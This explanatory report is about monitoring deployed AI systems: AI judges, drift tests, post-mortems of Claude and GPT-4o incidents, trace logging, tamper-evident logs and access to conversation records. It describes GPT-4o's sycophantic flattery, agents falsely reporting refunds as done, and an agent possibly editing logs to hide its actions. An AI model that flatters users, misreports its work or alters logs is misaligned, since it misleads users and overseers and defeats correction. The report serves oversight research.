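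The previous section described another correction, in which staff grade a random sample and add the average difference between their grades and the judge's. This method needs new labels from the system the shop now runs. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of it stayed reliable with poor judges, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates sometimes did worse than no correction.

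### How well do judges agree with people?

How often an AI judge agrees with the labels depends heavily on the task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97%). The researchers then used these error rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but the labelled set contained no pairs of that kind. The researchers call the assumption that the error rates still apply "plausible but untested".

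A judge can also give an accurate average while making many individual mistakes. The judge in the study of recommended products made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, leaving the overall rate off by only four percentage points. That may be good enough for a weekly chart but not for deciding which customers to contact. The study's labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it. A shop that measures its own judge should hide the verdict from the staff who label the data.

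A simple rule sometimes classifies transcripts more accurately than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared ways to detect whether an agent that had failed at a task claimed success or admitted the failure. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 83.5% of 200 transcripts, while labels based on a list of phrases such as "has been refunded" matched on 91.5%. The comparison favours the list because the sample left out transcripts that the list couldn't classify.

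All these measurements come from benchmarks or research datasets. They show what can go wrong with a judge, but the shop can learn little from them about how accurate its judge will be on its own customers' conversations.

### Has the judge or the model changed?

The judge usually runs on a provider's servers, so it too can change without notice. If the assistant's average grade falls, either the assistant has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li uses a set of "anchors", answers that people graded before monitoring began and that the judge regrades at regular intervals. The anchors stay the same, so a lasting change in their grades must come from the judge. If the alarm on the anchors sounds before the alarm on live answers, or within a set period after it, the software attributes the fall to the judge.

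Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the software detected a changed judge in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the grades of live answers, but the software still attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs. The usual practice of repeating a test at the 5% level after every new grade raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. Its main weakness is that when the judge and the assistant change at about the same time, it attributes the change to the judge, so the team could overlook a real decline in the assistant.

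Li also found that separate monitors for each topic detected a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when the strong judge graded 30% of the items.

A deployer can also check whether the model behind its assistant has changed by using model equality testing, which compares two samples of answers. The deployer saves answers to fixed prompts at launch, collects new ones later, and uses a statistical test such as maximum mean discrepancy to decide whether both samples could have come from the same model. This may take many requests because answers vary at random. If the share of replies to a prompt that begin with "Yes" fell from 70% to 60%, the deployer would need about 360 replies from each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

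Tracking log-probabilities can be much cheaper. Some providers return the probability of each token, so a one-token reply would show the fall from 70% to 60% almost directly. The shop would need only enough repeats to rule out small numerical variations from processing requests in batches. Like other drift tests that don't check replies against correct answers, neither test shows whether the new model is better or worse.

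### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Such tests work best when every request reaches the same model on properly configured servers. This stopped being true of Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding agent Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as before, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

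On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions could have Thai characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

Anthropic introduced the third fault on 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both dates), when it released new code for choosing tokens. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Without the workaround, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

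Users complained from early August, but at first their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and reversed the TPU change on 2 September. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began, but the correction took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. It rolled back the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident notice, the company had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September.

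Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to a small group first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

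The routing fault would have been hard to detect from an average score when it affected few requests. If a model normally gets 90% of test questions right but only 60% when they are misrouted, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.24 percentage points, which would take about 97,000 test questions to detect reliably. Misrouting 16% lowers it by almost five points, which could be detected with a few hundred questions, provided they went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It has also added a check for unexpected characters, which doesn't depend on an average because a single Thai word in an English answer is suspicious.

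### GPT-4o's flattery in 2025

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was different, because the software worked as intended and the company had tested the change on real users. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

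The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of each change.

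Before release, the update did well on most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the update on the strength of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

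OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and it has begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

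More participants in the A/B test would not necessarily have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret acting on it months later, after a short test has ended.

### Claude Code in 2026

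Anthropic had a similar episode in spring 2026, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three separate changes again affected different users at different times.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
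| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change made answers much faster but slightly worse, and the company misjudged whether users would prefer speed or quality. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Weeks of testing found no sign of harm from the instruction to keep messages short. Engineers saw a 3% drop in one evaluation only after they ran a broader set and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

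InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user outside the company, also found evidence of a decline. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms described in the two largely match. Any deployer that keeps records of its agent's steps can use her method, which doesn't require judging whether each answer was right.

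Anthropic wrote in its account of the episode that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the problems. User reports also helped reveal the 2025 faults and GPT-4o's sycophancy. These cases don't prove that users generally detect faults before tests do, because companies seldom publish post-mortems on faults their own tests caught.

### What user feedback can and can't show

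An attendee at the NIST workshops warned that unhappy users are more likely to respond, which makes a detailed complaint more useful than an average rating. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 customers are unhappy and 10% of them click thumbs-down, while 1% of the 9,500 satisfied customers click thumbs-up. Just over a third of the ratings will be negative, although only 5% of customers are unhappy. If the shop then makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and twice as many satisfied customers click it, the negative share falls to 21%, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

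Some people never respond. Dai and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that users may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

Customers can also rate only what they notice. The customer who was given the wrong refund deadline is pleased with the answer and may well click thumbs-up. She also doesn't repeat the question or ask for a human, so her behaviour wrongly suggests that the conversation succeeded. The shop would learn more by linking the conversation to the refund she disputed three weeks later.

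People also change how they use the system. Customers who learn that the assistant handles refunds badly may stop asking it about them, and its average rating will then rise even though the assistant hasn't improved. People find new uses too. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Fixed test prompts based on the previous year's questions would have missed these conversations.

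### Grading an agent's steps

An agent can change things as well as answer questions, and its final message may be wrong about what it did. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the system's records show that it has not, such as when it confirms a refund that was never issued.

Advani studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the database. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent falsely claimed success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail but 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The difference suggests independent checks prevent false claims, though Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause.

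Model judges were poor at detecting these cases. Five judges with five kinds of prompt never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), even when Advani gave them the full specification of the task. They tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same number of runs. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark, and a shop would have to label its own runs to train one. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

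The shop can check many tasks without a judge or a classifier. If the agent reports a refund, for example, a program can look for the payment in the accounts, which is stronger evidence than anything in the conversation.

Checking the outcome is still not enough, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. It might refund the correct amount without verifying the customer's identity, and the same omission could later send money to an impostor. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, found that 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes broke a procedure. A final answer can also hide loops and invalid tool calls, as Naveed and colleagues note, so a monitor has to examine the whole trace.

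However, grading every step gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of faultless 20-step runs. A program with fixed rules can do some of the checking instead, such as confirming that an identity check came before every refund, that the amount matched the order, and that the agent did not call the same tool ten times in a row. The judge can then be used for questions that no rule can settle, such as whether the agent understood what the customer wanted.

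## What do logs record, and what do they leave out?

The usual kinds of telemetry (metrics, logs and traces) preserve different amounts of detail about an agent's steps. A metric such as "41 refunds in the past hour" can show that something has changed, but not which customers it affected. A log entry can show that a customer received $80 at 10:00:04. With a trace, which consists of timed steps called spans, an engineer can follow that payment back to the customer's message and the document the agent relied on.

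Many teams record too little to investigate a fault. The practitioner survey by Naveed and colleagues cites work by Lewis and colleagues, who interviewed 20 practitioners and then ran a larger survey. The most prominent problem in production was a lack of the metrics, logs and user feedback that engineers need to reproduce and correct errors. The earlier survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that teams that monitor their models tend to look at inputs and outputs, which leaves out everything an agent does in between.

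### What a useful record holds

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, so one company's software can read records from another's. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields a program should fill in when it calls a model, searches documents or runs a tool. The table compares what an investigator would want with those conventions as they stood in April 2026. "Opt-in" means the software leaves a field out unless someone turns it on.

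| Item | What it helps to establish | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | Whether the provider switched models | Required if available; recommended |
| System prompt and its version | Whether an instruction caused the fault | Text is opt-in; no field for a version |
| Sampling settings | How much the answer could have varied | Temperature recommended; seed required if the request has one |
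| User's messages and the model's output | What the user asked and what the model answered | Opt-in |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model had the right facts | Opt-in |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did | Tool name recommended; arguments and results opt-in |
| Filter decisions | Whether a safety filter blocked an answer | No separate field; the reason the model stopped is recommended |
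| User and agent | Who asked, and which agent acted | Conversation identifier required if available; agents have separate conventions |

The first row needs two fields because a program may request "gpt-4" and receive a response from "gpt-4-0613". Recording both names would reveal some of the silent model updates described earlier, but only if the provider reports the new name. The field for the provider's name is less reliable, because several companies offer models through the same interface and the recording software has to infer which one is in use.

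By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, messages and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. If the shop's assistant wrongly told a customer she had 30 days to return a purchase, the default record could show which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used, but not the answer itself. The shop can instead store the text in the trace, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For busy production systems, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace, but it does not yet define a common way to write that reference. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, also describes an opt-in event that can carry the messages independently of the main trace, although not every programming language supports such events yet.

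The conventions still have "Development" status, as do OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The project has moved them to a separate repository, according to a notice titled *Generative AI semantic conventions*. For now, tools built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using their old format unless an operator opts in to the new one, so two services in the same organization may record the same fact under different names.

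### One refund as a trace

Suppose the shop lets its assistant pay refunds. The assistant's planner, a language model that decides each step, can call a payment tool and a retrieval service that searches the shop's policies. It can also ask a second agent, run by a courier company, to arrange collections. A customer asks to return an $80 coat she bought 20 days ago. The shop accepts returns only within 14 days, but she gets her money back.

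| Span | Start (seconds) | Duration (seconds) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.0 | 9.0 | Customer's request and final answer |
| Planner, first call | 0.1 | 1.6 | Asks for the returns policy |
| Retrieval service | 1.8 | 0.3 | Finds last year's policy, which allows 30 days |
| Planner, second call | 2.2 | 1.9 | Decides on a refund and a collection |
| Payment tool | 4.2 | 0.8 | Pays $80 and returns a payment number |
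| Courier's agent | 5.1 | 2.7 | Books a collection for Thursday |
| Planner, third call | 7.9 | 1.0 | Tells the customer what it has arranged |

All seven spans carry the same trace identifier. Each of the last six also records its parent, the span that started it, so software can reassemble the trace even if the records arrive out of order. An engineer reading this trace can see that the planner followed the policy it was given and that the policy was out of date.

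Now suppose that the retrieval service kept no records and the shop had left message capture off.

| Question | All records | Without the retrieval service's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the payment go through? | Yes, $80 | Yes, $80 |
| Did the assistant look up the policy? | Yes | Unknown, though there is a half-second gap between the planner's first two calls |
| What deadline did it find? | 30 days | Unknown |
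| Did the planner misread the policy? | No | Unknown |
| Which other customers were affected? | Those whose searches returned the same document | Unknown |

The shop would know it had lost $80, but not whether to delete a document, repair the search or change the planner. Message capture would have helped, because it would have recorded the text of the old policy in the input to the planner's second call.

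Even the complete trace leaves out who uploaded last year's policy, because the upload happened before the customer wrote. To find out, the shop needs a separate, timestamped record of changes to its documents, prompts and tools that it can compare with the traces.

### Split records and clocks

The courier keeps its own logs, so the shop's trace contains the request to the courier's agent and the reply but nothing in between. If the driver goes to the wrong address, the shop can check which address it sent but not what the courier's agent did with it. The companies can join their records only if both store the same trace identifier and are willing to share. Biswas, cited by Rao and colleagues, notes that even a single organisation can't take a complete snapshot of a large system, because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

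Different computers' clocks also disagree slightly. Suppose the shop requires an identity check before any refund. The account service records a successful check at 10:00:04.0 and the payment tool records the payment at 10:00:04.2. If the two clocks can differ by as much as half a second, these times don't prove that the check came first. For events at recorded times *t*₁ and *t*₂ and a largest possible clock difference ε, the order is certain only if

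$$|t_1-t_2|>\varepsilon$$

A better design could have the account service issue a random code after each successful check, and have the payment tool refuse to pay without that code. A payment record containing the code would then show that the check came first, even if the clocks were wrong.

### Sampling and storage

To save money, teams often keep only a sample of their traces. Suppose the shop keeps a random 1% of its 5,000 daily conversations, and the old policy affects 20 of them. The chance that it keeps none of the 20 is

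$$0.99^{20}\approx82\%$$

If one of those customers complains, there is only a 1% chance that the shop still has her conversation. The shop can count refunds across all traffic before it discards any traces, so sampling doesn't have to distort its metrics. But a rise in refunds wouldn't show that the old policy was the cause.

Services also have to coordinate their sampling. If the planner, retrieval service, payment tool and courier's agent each kept a random 10% independently, only one refund in 10,000 would have a complete trace. Usually, the first service decides whether to keep a trace and passes its decision on, so it has to decide before anyone knows how the task will end. The fields that OpenTelemetry lists as ones that can matter for sampling a model call and should be available when its span starts are the operation, provider, model, server address and port, none of which indicates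 whether a refund will be wrong.

The alternative is to hold each trace until the task ends and then decide whether to keep it. The shop could keep every trace with an error and a random 1% of the rest, but it would usually discard the coat refund, which raised no error. It would do better to also keep every trace in which money moves. But the shop then has to store every unfinished trace, and an agent's task can last for hours.

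Message text takes up much more space than ordinary telemetry, partly because agents repeat themselves. In a typical design, the program sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the recorded inputs come to

$$1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+20)=210{,}000\text{ tokens}$$

At about four bytes per token, that is 840 kilobytes per task, or around 1.5 terabytes a year for 5,000 tasks a day. Storing each message once and referring back to it would reduce the yearly total to about 150 gigabytes. The shop could afford either, but a provider with 100 million such tasks a day would add 84 terabytes daily if it stored everything in full.

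### Missing reasoning and failed reruns

The trace shows that the planner decided on a refund, but not necessarily why. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but some providers return only a summary of it or nothing. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that reasoning over several steps is also awkward to record because it doesn't fit a fixed structure. Where the text is missing, a token count may still show that the planner reasoned for longer than usual, but not that it misunderstood the policy. Even the full text might not explain the decision, because a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Baker and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, report promising early signs from monitoring this text but want more research on how to do it well.

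Engineers investigating ordinary software often rerun the failed request. With an agent, the second run may differ because outputs vary at random. Reusing a recorded seed, the number that starts the random draws, only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry. Longer tasks are harder to reproduce. If each step has a 95% chance of coming out the same way, a six-step task repeats exactly about 74% of the time and a 50-step task about 8%. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by then, and if the first run issued a refund, the customer's account will already show it.

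A complete record lets the engineer estimate how likely the mistake was, even though no single rerun reproduces the original. The engineer can give the planner its exact recorded input 100 times, using recorded tool results instead of calling the real tools so that nobody gets paid again, and count how often it approves the refund. If the mistake never appears in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

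### Logs that an agent can change

An agent that can run commands on a server may also be able to edit that server's logs. It might do so by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or to hide what it did. The simplest precaution is to send records to a separate system, where the agent's account can add entries but not edit or delete them.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and a different input will almost certainly give a different one. The software computes the fingerprint of each record *e* from that record and the previous fingerprint:

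$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},e_n)$$

If someone alters record 50 of 100, fingerprints 50 to 100 no longer match. An agent with full write access could recompute them all, so the shop must keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't reach.

In a press release, the VeritasChain Standards Organization proposes a framework for AI logs that combines hash chains with digital signatures and copies in external append-only logs. The organisation is promoting its own product and gives no test results, although the underlying techniques are well established. These techniques don't verify that an entry is true. If an agent writes "identity checked" without having checked, the chain will preserve the false entry, so the account service should write that record instead of the agent.

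### Which agent acted?

If every agent at the shop uses the same account, the payment tool will log only "shop assistant" as the source of each refund. After a wrong payment, investigators would want to know which agent sent the request, which running copy of it, on whose behalf and with what permission. The courier would find this even harder to trace because it sees only a request from another company.

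An agent identifier is a label or credential meant to answer these questions. Rao and colleagues, citing Chan and colleagues and South and colleagues, say the use of such identifiers is not yet standardised or mature. How to attach an identifier depends on what the agent produces. A program could add one to a payment request as a separate field, but an agent's text may be sent without such a field. Developers can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text, but Chan and colleagues note that hostile users may easily remove it. South and colleagues judge watermarks too unreliable for holding anyone accountable for an agent's actions.

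South and colleagues propose credentials for agents that extend OAuth 2.0, a standard protocol that lets an application use a person's account with limited permissions and without the password. In the coat example, such a credential could show the payment tool that the customer had authorised the shop's assistant to request a refund on this order. It would work between companies only if the courier accepted its format and trusted its issuer.

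A credential also proves only which agent made a request, not that the agent behaved as intended. If the shop replaces the model but keeps the identifier, two systems that behave differently will look like one unless the records also include the model and prompt versions. Chan and colleagues warn that identifiers could compromise privacy too, because the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who its user is.

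### Finding the step that went wrong

A trace can contain several mistakes, and the first isn't always responsible for the failure. One useful definition of the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. The engineer can test whether last year's policy was decisive by replacing it with the current one in the planner's recorded input and running the planner 100 times. If the planner refuses the refund 97 times, the old document was the main cause. If it still approves the refund 60 times, the planner is also faulty, and deleting the document won't be enough.

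Such tests take time, and many faults are too rare or complex to investigate this way. Naveed and colleagues cite interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, in which Shankar and colleagues found that rare errors and complicated pipelines were among the main difficulties in responding to problems in production. In their later review, Naveed and colleagues cite developer studies that argue records should link the user's outcome to the prompts, responses and intermediate steps that led to it.

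A language model may be unreliable at reading the trace and naming the faulty step, though it would be cheaper. The model judges in Advani's benchmark study were poor even at detecting false claims of success, and finding the step responsible requires more than noticing that something went wrong. Accuracy on short traces may also be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. A random guess has a one-in-six chance of naming the faulty step in a six-step trace, but only a one-in-50 chance in a 50-step trace. Before using a model for this, a team should test it on failures whose causes its engineers already know.

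### Standards for AI logging

The main international standard in preparation is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it contains an information model and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. The cover of the ISO/IEC draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), gives a voting period from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the text had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version as a project.

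A European companion standard, EN 18229-1, builds on the international text and relates it to the EU AI Act's logging duties, which a later section covers. According to Smith, it was at the enquiry stage in spring 2026, in which national standards bodies consult on a draft. The British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Under the draft, three situations trigger logging: routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and interventions by people. Logs must include times, component identifiers, user identifiers where privacy permits, and a detailed account of errors, with their codes, severity, retries and recovery. Much of this suits failures that the software detects. The coat refund produced no error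 code or retry, so a system could log errors thoroughly and still omit the document that caused the mistake, unless its designers had chosen to log retrieval.

According to VDE, the draft also sets no fixed schema for logs, and organisations can implement logging in software, hardware or both. Its annex offers a sample data structure that they can adapt. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover medical devices as well as chatbots. However, the shop and the courier could both comply and still be unable to join their records of the same refund, unless they had also agreed on common fields and a shared trace identifier.

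## Who is able and allowed to see the records?

No single party sees everything that happens when people use an AI system. In the refund case, the conversation passed through the model developer's servers, but the developer didn't know about the shop's returns policy or the later dispute. The shop knew about both but couldn't inspect the model, and the customer couldn't tell whether anyone else had received the same answer.

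In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should collect and connect information on model integration and use, application use, and incidents and impacts. The table applies these three categories to the parties in the refund case.

| Party | Model integration and use | Application use | Incidents and impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How much traffic each customer sends | The text of requests, if law and contract allow staff to read it | Little, unless someone reports back |
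| Deployer (the shop) | Its own use of the model | Its own customers' conversations | Complaints and disputed refunds |
| User | Often not even the model's name | Her own conversation | What happened to her |
| Researchers and authorities | What companies disclose | Published summaries and public datasets | Press reports, complaints and court files |

Suppose 300 shops use the same model, and each gets one complaint a month about a refund rule the model invented. Each shop would probably treat its complaint as a one-off, and the developer would see only ordinary traffic. Someone who could connect the complaints to the model would see 300 similar failures a month.

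Technical access is just as uneven. Vadlamani and colleagues report that a company's internal teams can typically examine the model and its training data, while outside auditors get partial access and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and users can usually only enter inputs and read the outputs. Even full access to a model doesn't reveal its effects, such as whether a customer got her money back.

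### Limits on reading conversations

A company may hold records that its staff aren't allowed to read or share. The European data-protection principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and contracts add further limits. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that a company can't legally share some personal data in activity logs without consent, and that its privacy commitments to enterprise customers may also prevent sharing.

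Some records do not exist when an investigator needs them. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when businesses build on its models through the API, the company removes their inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. It never logs this data for businesses that have a zero data retention agreement.

A hospital has good reason to want such an agreement, but it leaves the provider with nothing to examine after a complaint. Even a 30-day retention period can be too short. In the Air Canada case, the passenger sent his screenshot 86 days after the conversation. A deployer that wants to investigate late complaints therefore has to keep its own records and protect them.

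People read some chatbot conversations. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that prosecutors charged a Florida woman after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action against OpenAI alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

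### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can overrule a company's deletion policy. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users' wishes and privacy laws called for deletion. By May it had not told the court whether it would voluntarily separate or anonymise those conversations.

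On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. According to OpenAI, the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most API customers, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or businesses with zero retention. A district judge upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

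The general duty lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

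The preservation order did not require OpenAI to give the logs to anyone, but other orders did. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). That is a small share of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to prevent the reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

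The news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 14 August OpenAI urged the court to reject the request and denied violating a preservation order.

The case gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, because any log they store for monitoring may later become evidence against them. It also gives customers a reason to ask for zero retention, since the order couldn't apply to conversations that OpenAI had never stored.

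### How Clio summarises conversations

A provider can study conversations in bulk without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to do this. The system works in four main steps, each with its own privacy measure.

| Step | What happens | Privacy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extract features | A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done | The prompt tells the model to omit private information |
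| Cluster | Software converts the answers to embeddings and groups similar ones | Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations |
| Summarise | A model examines a sample from each group and writes a title and description | The prompt again excludes private information |
| Check | A model reviews each description | Clio removes any group whose description contains private information |

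Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to a narrower group, such as help with writing a dark comedy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the shop could process each day's 5,000 conversations for about $2.40.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions.

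The 94% measures how well Clio identifies topics, not whether the assistant's answers were right. If the shop ran Clio, it might learn that 400 customers had asked about returns, but probably not that the assistant had given some of them the wrong deadline. Clio also can't establish intent, since a request for a list of a company's employees might come from a recruiter or a fraudster. It analyses only what people type, so it can't show what they did afterwards.

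Clio would also miss rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues call this loss of detail a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and warn that Clio can't prove a harmful pattern is absent.

Anthropic accepts less privacy when it looks for abuse. Its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses any individual's behaviour. That can apply only to studies of general usage, because in safety investigations Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations. In one investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single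 conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### Letting outside researchers use the data

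In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot. The groups were a language-technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford (the Human Information Processing Lab), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but the groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed it.

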